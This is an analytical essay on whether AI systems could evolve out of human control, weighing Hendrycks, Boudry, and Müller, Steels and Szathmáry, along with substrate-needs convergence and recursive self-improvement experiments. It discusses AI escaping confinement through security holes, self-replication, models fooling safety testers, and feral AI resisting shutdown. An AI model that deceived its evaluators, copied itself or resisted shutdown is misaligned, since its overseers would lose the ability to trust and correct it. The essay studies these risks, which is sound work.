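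The argument from domestication is the more persuasive part of the reply. Dogs in a breeding programme compete to reproduce, yet many are docile because breeders selected for docility. If AI companies, customers and regulators want helpful and obedient AI, that kind of AI will be copied most. Boudry and Friederich argue that this holds even when companies compete fiercely, and they draw analogies with aviation and nuclear energy. Aviation is a good precedent for failures that everybody notices, since a crash is public, investigators trace its cause, and passengers can choose another airline. The analogy is poor when an AI's failures stay hidden or mostly hurt people other than the customer.

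Their reassurance doesn't extend to superintelligent AI that goes feral, which they expect would resist attempts to reprogram it or switch it off.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, independently reached a similar view. *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) compares how organisms and AI systems are selected. An organism has to survive as a whole to reproduce, so every living thing descends from an unbroken line of ancestors that kept themselves alive. AI developers select parameters, designs and training procedures for how well they perform tasks, which doesn't reward an individual system for continuing to exist. Many AI products also combine several models that start up for one task and then shut down, so it isn't obvious what such a system would preserve if it tried to preserve itself.

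Drexler thinks selection pushes AI towards pleasing people, and that this could itself be catastrophic. His example is the social media algorithm that causes addiction and polarisation by promoting whatever holds people's attention, which is what its owners selected it to do. He also accepts that AI can show self-preserving behaviour, because it imitates human writing, because of how developers train it, or because of economic pressure on AI-run companies. But he regards such behaviour as an avoidable result of particular choices. His main worry is AI that evolves against human interests while people willingly make every copy. Such AI wouldn't need to escape, and R would stay above 1 only as long as people kept wanting more of it.

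### Whether market choice is natural selection

Part of this disagreement is about what "natural selection" means. The philosopher Robert Brandon, whom *The causes of COVID-19* quotes, considers artificial selection one type of natural selection, and Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeding. Hendrycks is right, in this broad sense, that markets subject AI to natural selection. Human Progress, which presents a popular version of the domestication argument, agrees that the market constantly weeds out unsuccessful AIs.

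Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two senses of "natural selection". His argument needs a single sense in which AI development is subject to natural selection and natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. The broad sense includes selective breeding, which produced poodles, so the claim about selfishness is false in that sense. The claim is much more plausible in the narrow sense, in which nobody chooses who reproduces, but today's AI development doesn't fit that description.

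He could repair the argument by dropping the general law about natural selection, but he would then have to show directly that customers, companies and armies reward deception and power-seeking, either because they want these traits or because they can't detect them. His story about agents with looser rules is an argument of this kind. Whether it is right depends on what buyers want and can detect, which a definition of natural selection can't settle.

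Similarly, calling AI "domesticated" doesn't prove that anyone controls it. Biologists often take domestication to mean that people are in control, but Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than this implies. They also find that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from the rest.

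### The case for evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use "evolvable AI" to mean AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They are more cautious than Hendrycks in their claims about the present. By Boudry's account, they agree that breeding differs fundamentally from blind evolution, and they don't claim that the dangerous kind of evolution has already begun. They argue that AI research is moving towards it.

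Breeder scenarios are already common. Genetic algorithms, which make slightly altered copies of the best candidate solutions to a problem and test them, go back to the 1960s. Developers now apply the same idea to prompts and to whole models. For ecosystem scenarios, Müller and colleagues rely on experiments in which programs competed for memory and processing time without anyone choosing the winners. Parasites and deception appeared in these experiments. Breeding under human control doesn't automatically lead to uncontrolled evolution, so Müller and colleagues have to explain how people might lose control of the breeding.

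One reason is that developers select AI for intelligence. Farmers choose animals and crops for traits such as the taste of the milk or the size of the stalks, which have little to do with whether the farmer stays in charge. People's greater intelligence, by contrast, is largely why they control cattle. Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He argues that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to dominate, which has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

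A standard equation from the genetics of breeding, due to Russell Lande, helps to locate the disagreement, although neither side uses it. Suppose developers select for both capability and docility. Average docility then changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar{d} = G_{dd}\,\beta_d + G_{cd}\,\beta_c.$$

Here $\beta_d$ and $\beta_c$ measure how strongly developers select for docility and for capability, and $G_{dd}$ measures the heritable variation in docility. The covariance $G_{cd}$ measures whether the two traits go together, and it is negative if more capable variants tend to be less docile. Suppose $G_{dd}$ is 1 and $G_{cd}$ is −0.3. If developers select for capability with strength 1 and for docility with strength 0.2, docility falls by 0.1 per generation even though they are trying to increase it. If they double the strength of selection for docility to 0.4, docility rises by 0.1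 per generation.

$G_{cd}$ is zero for Boudry's chess computers, but a chess program can only output moves, and getting better at chess doesn't help it do anything else. An agent that gets better at finding security holes also gets better at breaking out of the computer that confines it. This doesn't give it a motive to escape, which is mostly what Boudry is arguing about, whereas Müller and colleagues are arguing about ability. Selection for milk yield also isn't quite as harmless as the comparison suggests, since decades of it made dairy cows less fertile, until breeders began to select for fertility as well. Developers can likewise counteract a bad correlation if they can measure docility and are willing to give up some capability for it.

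Müller and colleagues also doubt that there is a single breeder. Some developers publish their models' weights, which users, hobbyists and competitors can then copy and modify. A company might select for docility, a social media platform for virality, and a criminal for the ability to attack. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that domestication has nearly always worked this way. Thousands of people bred dogs and medieval crops without a central plan, and the results varied because the breeders wanted different things. He thinks a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish.

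He is probably right about AI as a whole, but one escape would be enough to produce feral AI. Variety makes it more likely that some AI turns out badly, even though it makes it less likely that every AI does. If each of 10,000 independent breeders had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a variant that could spread by itself, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do so.

Boudry says that criminals who breed harmful AI are still breeders. He attributes the harm to human intentions, as with cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive, and sees no reason to call the AI selfish. Müller and colleagues ask whether the people or the plants were in control when people bred sugar beet for more sugar or cannabis for more THC, the drug's main active ingredient. Boudry likens the idea that the plants were in control to saying that poodle genes manipulate people into liking fluffy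 dogs.

His point about blame is fair, but it doesn't remove the danger. A criminal who wants malware to spread widely and avoid detection selects for exactly the traits a feral replicator needs, and could then lose control of the malware. A commenter on Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs, unlike wolves, still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they keep many of the traits breeders gave them. By the same reasoning, an escaped customer-service agent, unlike an escaped cyberweapon, might be fairly gentle for a while.

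Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming" in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. AI can inherit what earlier copies learned, so Boudry can't rely so heavily on the long periods that evolution usually takes to produce selfish drives. But inherited notes might spread useful tricks, such as a way of avoiding deletion, without producing a general drive to survive.

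Müller and colleagues use the rabies virus as an example of a simple manipulator. It has only five genes, but it can make an animal aggressive while filling its saliva with virus, so that the animal's bites infect others. Because manipulation doesn't take intelligence, they care less about when AI reaches human-level intelligence than about when it becomes complex enough to evolve greater complexity. But rabies evolved over a very long time with nobody controlling its copying, so the example doesn't show how quickly an AI could acquire the ability to manipulate.

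They describe the possible result as a new major transition in evolution. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith developed this idea in the 1990s to describe events such as the origin of complex cells from simpler microbes and of many-celled bodies from single cells. In many of these transitions, things that once reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. But Szathmáry himself warns that AI may replace humans or at least dominate them, which would be closer to one species displacing another than to the two combining into a larger whole. This outcome fits the theory better as a new way of passing on information, a kind of change that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also counted among the major transitions.

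### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry published his criticisms in Quillette in May 2026, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and then condensed them into a commentary for PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. In the commentary, he accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but says the paper overstates how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond with a general appeal to caution and several specific arguments.

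They invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They think the only acceptable approach is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse. They are alarmed that their judgement agrees with Hendrycks's, but this agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be, because they take one of their main arguments from his paper.

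In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that precaution can also cause deaths. He blames it for premature deaths from fossil-fuel pollution where countries rejected nuclear power, for blindness where they banned Golden Rice (a crop modified to supply vitamin A), and for the suspension of a COVID-19 vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. He allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may justify a special rule.

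His examples all involve technologies with large benefits, and they count against a rule that would stop AI development whenever some expert feared the worst. They are a much weaker argument against restricting feral AI, because hardly anyone would benefit from programs that copy themselves across other people's computers. Boudry himself supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree on this point.

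Müller and colleagues argue that even breeder scenarios can go wrong. As AI becomes more complex, people will have to judge it by its behaviour, which they call phenotypic testing, and behaviour is a poor guide to rare catastrophic failures. Even if a model passes 10,000 independent tests for such failures, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Copies that carry out a million similar tasks a day could still fail about 300 times a day. Müller and colleagues add that making AI more useful may make it less controllable, so developers will face pressure to accept the risk.

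Boudry points out that breeders have always worked like this. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics, and he and Friederich had already conceded that AI engineers may be returning to such methods. But a dog that bites someone after years of good behaviour harms only those near it, whereas a hidden flaw in a popular AI model is present in every copy.

### Deception without a motive

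The original paper mentions models that deceive, and models with hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour that survive normal safety measures. Boudry thinks such deception is only apparent, because language models continue the kind of text people give them. A model in a story about a rogue AI will act like a rogue AI, just as it will declare its love in a romance. Müller and colleagues reply that deception, however it arises, gives AI leverage over people, which it could use to gain further abilities, including replication with heritable variation.

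In his rejoinder, Boudry adds that deception, as defined in biology, benefits the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth with misleading wing patterns doesn't know it is deceiving predators, but its genes become more common if the patterns fool them. He argues that a language model in use gets no comparable benefit, because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone.

This is usually true of a single conversation with a customer, but much less clearly true of the tests that decide which model a company releases. A variant that merely looks safe to its testers may be copied millions of times, while one that looks dangerous is not copied at all, so fooling the testers affects reproduction whether or not the model wants anything. Similarly, rice farmers pulled up barnyard grass wherever they recognised it, and over the centuries this weeding caused the grass to evolve seedlings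 that look like rice.

The weed had an advantage over a model in a laboratory because it made its own seeds. Farmers could only remove plants, whereas a company controls both the copying and the removal of its models. Companies can also retrain a model that they catch deceiving people, and Boudry says that they invariably do. He cites the writer Will Rinehart's observation that newer models score better on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Better scores are encouraging, but the models could be safer or just better at passing the tests. To find out which, developers would need evidence that the model can't easily adapt to, such as results from unannounced checks or from examining how the model works internally.

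If testers do favour deceptive models, the outcome could still be a breeder scenario, because people would be choosing every copy, although they would be choosing badly. Whether such a model then spread without human help would depend on its abilities and on the security of the computers around it.

### Who controls copying now

In an older essay, *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a scientist recalls that the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg once tried to persuade him that computers would evolve into humanity's successors. He replied that this couldn't happen unless computers learned to replicate without human help and kept getting better at it. Hendrycks would disagree, since he thinks people could lose control while still doing the copying. But the essay's condition is sensible for growth that nobody can stop, because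 a population that depends on people for every copy stops growing when they refuse to make more.

Whether people or AI systems make the copies is an empirical question. A company that keeps its weights private decides how many copies run on its servers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, but a person still normally decides to start each copy. Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions to do so, and to others in which agents copied themselves by exploiting security holes. They say this replication isn't yet a consequence of evolution but makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry's rejoinder doesn't discuss these experiments, although they are the most direct evidence offered against his claim that AI remains fully domesticated. But neither side cites an AI population that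 has kept reproducing in the open for many generations.

The two sides also argued over a comparison with COVID-19. Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, whereas people have bred AI throughout its existence. Müller and colleagues say they meant that scientists knew the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have limited them. Boudry doubts that anyone could have listed every route, and he expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AIs would cause trouble. If he is right, there is also reason to doubt that companies would recognise a dangerous variant in time.

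Further evidence could settle much of this if researchers agreed on what to measure. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, support the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios but argue that regulators can't use it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing how evolvable a deployed AI system is, including the software around the model, as well as how capable or deceptive the model is. Two useful measurements would be the share of new copies that start without a person's decision and how much the differences between those copies persist in their descendants. If both were close to zero, Boudry's description of the present would be accurate. If both rose, the transition that Müller and colleagues warn about would be happening, whatever people called it.

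### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

So far, humans and AI have been separate populations, one of which might lose control of the other. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that the two may instead become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination. This would be a major evolutionary transition of the kind that produced complex cells. Mitochondria, which supply those cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but now reproduce only inside cells.

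Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* describes how this might begin. People and their AI devices would have to keep changing in response to each other in ways that affected how well they survived and reproduced, and the results would have to pass to the next generation. Rainey suggests that parents could copy the contents of their devices to their children's devices. Pairs of humans and AIs would then meet Lewontin's conditions, because the pairs would differ, the differences would be heritable, and some pairs would leave more descendants than others. The merger wouldn't require planning or any change to human genes.

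The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes a possible future in which humans supply energy and reproduction while AI handles most of the information. Rainey and Hochberg call the idea speculative, but they see early signs of it. AI already influences whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they receive, and people increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. Rainey and Hochberg also warn that AI evolving along Darwinian lines could develop in unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable ways.

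Today's AI most clearly fails to meet the inheritance rule. A child doesn't inherit a parent's assistant, and a company can update the assistants of millions of unrelated people on the same day. This affects whether the partnership would be good for people. Microbes that pass only from parent to child do well when their hosts have healthy children, so selection tends to make them helpful. Microbes that jump between unrelated hosts, as AI products do, can spread even if they do harm.

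The partners would also evolve at very different speeds. Software that copied itself daily would go through about 11,000 generations in one human generation of about 30 years. If its copies competed during that time, they could evolve to serve themselves long before selection among human families had any noticeable effect. Rainey's partnership would therefore need a way to limit copying within each human lifetime, much as a body has to limit the multiplication of its own cells.

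## Whether evolution could be prevented by exact copying

Selection requires differences between copies. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so the designers of a self-replicating AI, or the AI itself, might be able to stop it from evolving. The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who has written several essays explaining Landry's work, argue that nothing could prevent evolution in the long run. They call their theory substrate-needs convergence, where "substrate" means the physical material a system is made of. It is the most direct claim that AI would *necessarily* get out of control.

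*Substrate Needs Convergence*, an Alignment Forum introduction to the theory, limits the theory to AI that forms a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem. Such AI would have to run its own mines, power stations and chip factories. A replicator on hijacked TV boxes doesn't qualify, because people make the boxes and pay for the electricity. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR thinks self-sufficient AI is nearly imminent, while Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks it may never arrive.

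### Landry and Ellen's argument

Will Petillo sets out the argument in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped edit. Hardware wears out, so a self-sufficient AI would have to keep making and installing new parts. It would also keep learning new code. Both the parts and the code would vary. Cosmic rays might flip bits, the AI might learn code from new inputs, or existing components might end up connected in new ways.

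Some variants would happen to affect the world in ways that kept them in use or led to more of them, and those variants would become more common. Landry and Ellen think this would happen even inside a single AI, because they treat the AI as a population of parts.

The AI could try to suppress unwanted variants. In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen divides control into five steps: detecting what is going on, modelling it, simulating its effects, comparing them with the AI's values, and correcting the difference. He argues that control is always incomplete, because a controller can track only a tiny share of the effects that all the components have on the world. He thinks more intelligence wouldn't solve this, because it requires more components, which can interact in many more ways. Some variants would therefore escape correction, and selection would act on them.

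The remaining premise is that machines and people need different conditions. Silicon melts at about 1,400 °C, and chip factories use chemicals that are deadly to humans. In *the convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen argues that the conditions suited to hardware mostly don't overlap with those suited to people. If selection favours parts that make the world more suitable for producing more parts, the Earth will eventually become uninhabitable, even if the AI started out wanting to protect people. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for general readers, calls long-term control of such AI from outside "strictly impossible".

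Defenders and critics agree that the crux is Petillo's fifth step, the claim that keeping an AI's values in place takes more control than any system could have. Petillo leaves out the proof. When a reader asked where to find it, a defender of the theory replied that people first had to understand the argument's overall structure.

Without that proof, the conclusion doesn't follow. No controller can track everything, but it may still track enough. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking individual air molecules. Ellen considers temperature a misleading example, because selection would also favour countless subtler conditions that nobody could measure. But an AI with the goal of keeping people alive wouldn't need to measure every condition. It could monitor people's health and look for a cause whenever it got worse. It might find the cause too late, which is a serious risk but not a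 logical certainty.

### How exact copies can be

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gave the main reason for doubting that replicators must evolve in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He was answering a prediction that natural selection would continue wherever competitors with limited resources could pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asked how much selection there would be, and used an equation named after the geneticist George Price. In its simplest form it reads

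$$\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z),$$

where $z$ is an inherited trait, $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in its average from one generation to the next, and $w$ is the number of offspring relative to the population's average. If every copy has the same $z$, the covariance is zero and the average never changes, however fiercely the copies compete.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a microscopic machine that copies itself from encrypted instructions. Because of the encryption, changing a single bit scrambles all the instructions, so a copying error produces a useless machine instead of a slightly different one.

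A checksum gives an AI's files similar protection. It is a short number that a program calculates from the whole file. The parent sends its original checksum along with the file, and the new machine recalculates the number from what it received. If the two differ, the new machine discards the file and asks for another. A checksum of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible values, and a damaged file in effect gets one of them at random, so it passes with probability

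$$2^{-b}.$$

Suppose a population makes 100,000 copies a day and 1% of them contain an error, a far higher rate than on ordinary computers. A 32-bit checksum would miss about one damaged copy in 4.3 billion. At 1,000 damaged copies a day, it would miss one about every 12,000 years.

Most of these errors would be useless or harmful. Suppose one in a thousand helps a copy spread 3% better. By the rule Yudkowsky uses, such a variant has about a 6% chance of taking over the population instead of dying out through bad luck. A variant that will take over would then arise about every 17 days without the checksum, and about every 200 million years with it. Many programs use 256-bit checksums, which would make the wait far longer than the age of the universe.

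Ellen objects that error correction selects for the variants it can't detect, much as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue about imperfect controls in general. This objection is good against monitors that look for suspicious behaviour but much weaker against checksums. Changing one bit of a file gives it an unrelated checksum, so variants can't evolve towards passing the check in small steps.

A better objection, from a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, is that a single mutation might be enough to cause a disaster, without anything complicated having to evolve. For example, replicators might have a built-in switch that stops them from copying. If an error breaks the switch in one of them, its offspring inherit the broken switch and multiply without limit. A checksum makes this very unlikely but not impossible, so a switch inside the replicator shouldn't be the only limit on its numbers.

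Designers can also add redundancy. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg explained on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that once error-prone processes are reliable enough, combining them makes the error rate much lower. If three processes each make a mistake once in a thousand times, and the system goes with the majority, it is wrong only about three times in a million. One of Petillo's critics suggested that a superintelligent AI could build 100 layers of defence, so that if one layer malfunctioned, the other 99 would report it.

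This works only if the layers fail independently. If each layer independently missed a tenth of harmful changes, the chance that all 100 would miss a given change would be $10^{-100}$. But if one harmful change in a million is of a kind that no layer can detect, adding layers will never reduce the failure rate below one in a million.

### When copying is too inaccurate

Evolution also breaks down if copying is too unreliable. The chemist Manfred Eigen described this limit, the error threshold, in 1971. *Huge progeny production during the transient of a quasi-species model* (2010) explains that he was modelling the replicators that existed before life, which could not correct copying mistakes.

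Suppose that a sequence has $L$ symbols, that copying gets each one wrong with probability $u$, and that the best sequence leaves $\sigma$ times as many offspring as its mutants. A copy is exact with probability $(1-u)^L$. If mutations never restore the original, the best sequence survives only if

$$\sigma(1-u)^L > 1, \qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad L < \frac{\ln\sigma}{u}.$$

Above the threshold, the best sequence disappears among its mutants. The population may survive, but it loses the information that made the best sequence successful.

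The same could happen to an AI's inherited notes. Suppose the notes contain 50 useful pieces of advice, each copy rewrites them in its own words, and families with the full set leave twice as many copies as the others. If rewriting spoils each piece 2% of the time, only 36% of copies inherit the full set. Since $2 \times 0.36$ is less than 1, the full set eventually vanishes. If rewriting spoils each piece 1% of the time, 61% of copies inherit the full set, and it lasts.

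The boundary isn't always this sharp. *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift*, a review of mathematical models of evolution, includes cases with no threshold, in which the population gets gradually worse as mutations become more frequent. Notes might behave like this, because an agent that has lost one useful tip can still use the other 49. But *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) extends Eigen's idea of a threshold from molecules to evolving programs.

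*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains the paradox that the threshold created for early life. Without error correction, only short sequences could last, but short sequences couldn't hold the instructions for error correction. An AI avoids this problem because people have already written the software that checks its files.

Evolution that relies on copying errors needs them to be common enough to produce variety and rare enough for useful changes to last. An AI that can edit its files can evolve without such errors by making a change on purpose and then copying the result exactly.

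### Faults that exact copying leaves in place

In the discussion under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a defender of the theory conceded that computers can reliably correct errors in individual bits. The defenders are more concerned about faults that appear when a system interacts with the world. Their example is a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, even though the company and its regulator had procedures to prevent such failures. Somebody had left out the bolts, a mistake that checking the aircraft's software wouldn't have caught.

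The example shows that control can fail, but not that failures evolve, because other aircraft don't inherit one aircraft's missing bolts. Exact copying would pass on a design flaw, but every copy would have it, so selection couldn't make it more common.

Some physical faults could be inherited. Yudkowsky considers a machine with a defective arm that builds the same defect into its offspring, even though the offspring's instructions are perfect. The defect saves one atom and shortens the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, an advantage of one part in 100 million. A defect in an automated chip factory could matter much more, particularly if the factory makes parts for other factories. Checksums on the software wouldn't detect it, so the AI would have to inspect the parts as well.

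### Variation on purpose

A checksum doesn't protect against changes that agents make on purpose to the notes, tools and prompts they pass on. The agent will calculate a new checksum for the edited file, so the checksum will match whether the edit was good or bad.

Suppose that every copy in the population that makes 100,000 copies a day edits its notes once before passing them on, and that one edit in a thousand gives the same 3% advantage as before. About six variants that could each take over would then arise every day, instead of one every 200 million years. The share of useful edits might be higher than one in a thousand, since the agent can think about what to change.

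Several of Petillo's critics reply that a superintelligent AI would see the danger and refuse to modify itself. It could merge its parts, stay simple enough to monitor, or shut itself down. Petillo doubts this would be enough, because an AI that limited itself would lose out to one someone else built without such limits. He also points out that a widespread AI might try to shut down too late, and the parts hardest to switch off would remain.

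His point about competition may well be right, but it weakens the claim of impossibility. If the trouble comes from somebody building an unrestrained rival, then it depends on what developers do and what governments allow, as in Hendrycks's argument, and no longer follows from the limits of control.

An AI could also protect its goals while still learning, by locking its weights and core instructions and letting only its notes change. This would be safer than unrestricted editing, but tricks for avoiding deletion could still spread through the notes.

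### How long it would take

A critic of Petillo's essay suspected that its argument works only over infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. Petillo replied that the argument assumes neither infinite time nor a timescale too long to matter. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that selection among the parts of a self-sufficient AI would wipe out the ecosystem in less than 500 years. Landry thinks such AI would evolve much faster than life did, because it would start with abilities people had already developed, spread code in milliseconds and make new hardware within weeks.

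These are reasons to expect fast evolution, but they don't establish a date. Ellen also cites a trend in energy use that, if it continued, would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. That is an argument against endless growth in energy use, whoever is in charge of it, but it is little help in estimating how quickly selection would change an AI's behaviour. Ellen acknowledges that he hasn't calculated the rate of evolution.

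Yudkowsky's figures allow a rough estimate of how long a variant might take to spread. A variant with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations. That is about two years if a generation lasts a day, as it might for software, and 64 years if it lasts a month, as it might for hardware. With an advantage of 0.1%, spreading takes about 63 years for the software and 1,900 for the hardware. A dangerous trait might also require many such changes in succession, and an AI that noticed one of them spreading could use that time to reverse it.

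Replication doesn't necessarily lead to evolution. A replicator that copies all its files exactly, including its notes, could go for millions of years without a useful change to its software. It could still multiply, but a single patch might stop it for good. That is less likely with agents that edit their notes.

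## Whether self-improvement makes growth unstoppable

An agent that rewrites its own notes may get better at its work, and if that work includes rewriting, each improvement could make the next one easier. The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in general form in 1965, in a passage reprinted in Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

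The argument from recursive self-improvement is about growth in capability, not in the number of copies. The geneticist W. F. Bodmer accepts in *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* that self-improvement could cause problems, but points out that "it is not replication".

Companies might still use copying to speed up the process. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a scenario from Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, in which a company builds an AI as good as a top human researcher and runs thousands or millions of copies, whereas he thinks perhaps only a few dozen people drive the biggest innovations today. But the company would start each copy on its own computers and could shut them down.

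### How returns to research shape the curve

A simple model shows what Good's conclusion depends on. Let $A$ be an AI's capability and $t$ be time, and suppose that

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^p.$$

The constant $c$ sets the overall speed, and $p$ measures how strongly capability speeds up improvement. Doubling capability multiplies the speed of improvement by $2^p$. With $c = 1$ and $A$ starting at 1, the solutions are $(1 + t/2)^2$ for $p = 0.5$, $e^t$ for $p = 1$, and $1/(1 - t/2)^2$ for $p = 1.5$.

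| | A at t = 1 | A at t = 1.8 | A at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.6 | 4 |
| p = 1 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| p = 1.5 | 4 | 100 | diverges |

The AI improves itself in all three cases. With $p = 0.5$, each doubling of capability takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. With $p = 1$, every doubling takes the same time. With $p = 1.5$, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time.

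Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They conclude, contrary to Good, that an explosion might not follow even if AI did all the research, because ideas could become harder to find as the easy ones ran out.

They apply the test to algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers find ways to reach the same capability with less training computation. By their account, such discoveries cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. In their basic model,

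$$p = r + s k.$$

Here $r$ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones, $s$ how strongly AI capability speeds up research, and $k$ how strongly better algorithms raise capability. Each number gives the percentage effect of a 1% increase. If $r$ is 0.3, $k$ is 1 and $s$ is 0.5, then $p$ is 0.8 and progress slows unless people add more researchers or computing power. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and $s$ rises to 0.8, then $p$ is 1.1 and progress accelerates even without more researchers or computing power. In industries from farming to semiconductors, $r$ has been well below 1, so an explosion would depend on AI's contribution to research.

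### Why the curve would break

No machine can become infinitely capable, so the model must fail before $t = 2$ in the third case. In practice $p$ wouldn't stay constant, because even a brilliant AI researcher has to wait for experiments to finish and needs processors to run them on. Cunningham and colleagues also list shortages of human judgement, data, and computing power for training as possible bottlenecks.

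A process can go only as fast as its slow parts allow, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI did 80% of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would finish only five times as fast. The same applies to algorithms. If a model uses half its computation on each of two processes and AI eliminates the computation needed for one, the total falls by only half.

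Data may be another limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can write its own practice problems in mathematics and coding, because checking an answer is easier than finding one. Many other skills have no such easy way to check answers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI could get rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work.

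They expect AI to help with some parts of research more than others, probably producing "growth spurts" that stall when the parts it helps less become the bottleneck. A company can relieve some shortages by spending its growing revenue on more processors, though that takes longer than editing code.

As with the logistic ceiling on copies, how high the limit is matters more than whether one exists. If growth followed the third curve until capability had risen a hundredfold, it would reach that level at $t = 1.8$, compared with 4.6 for exponential growth and 18 for $p = 0.5$. Growth that fast could be dangerous even if it didn't last.

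### An AI that edits its own code

Researchers have already built small versions of Good's loop. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that breeds coding agents from an archive. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test the changes instead.

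The experiment began with one agent, which could run commands and edit files and relied on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 80 rounds, a program picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studied the records of its test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code to produce an offspring. The program kept the offspring if it worked and could still edit code.

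The best score on SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included more precise editing tools and a routine that made several attempts at a task and picked the best.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write all the modifications. Scores still improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is good evidence that the improved agents were better at making improvements, as Good's argument requires, but not that $p$ was above 1. A run took about two weeks, and the agents could change only the software around the language model, not the model itself. When the researchers swapped in the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent scored 59.5% with no further changes to its code.

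The researchers chose the tests and the rules for picking parents and deciding what to keep, and the agents couldn't alter any of these. The system is therefore a breeder scenario, even though the AI wrote the variations. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, *Hyperagents*, that can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. Letting an AI set the tests would be a bigger step towards losing control, since it could then decide what counts as an improvement.

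### What the laboratories report

AI companies increasingly use AI to improve their language models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports from the company's own records that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase in May, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

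Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In a test of making a small training program run faster, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The evidence that Claude can judge what to do next is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude for the next step. Its best model's suggestion beat the human choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the human choice only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged both comparisons.

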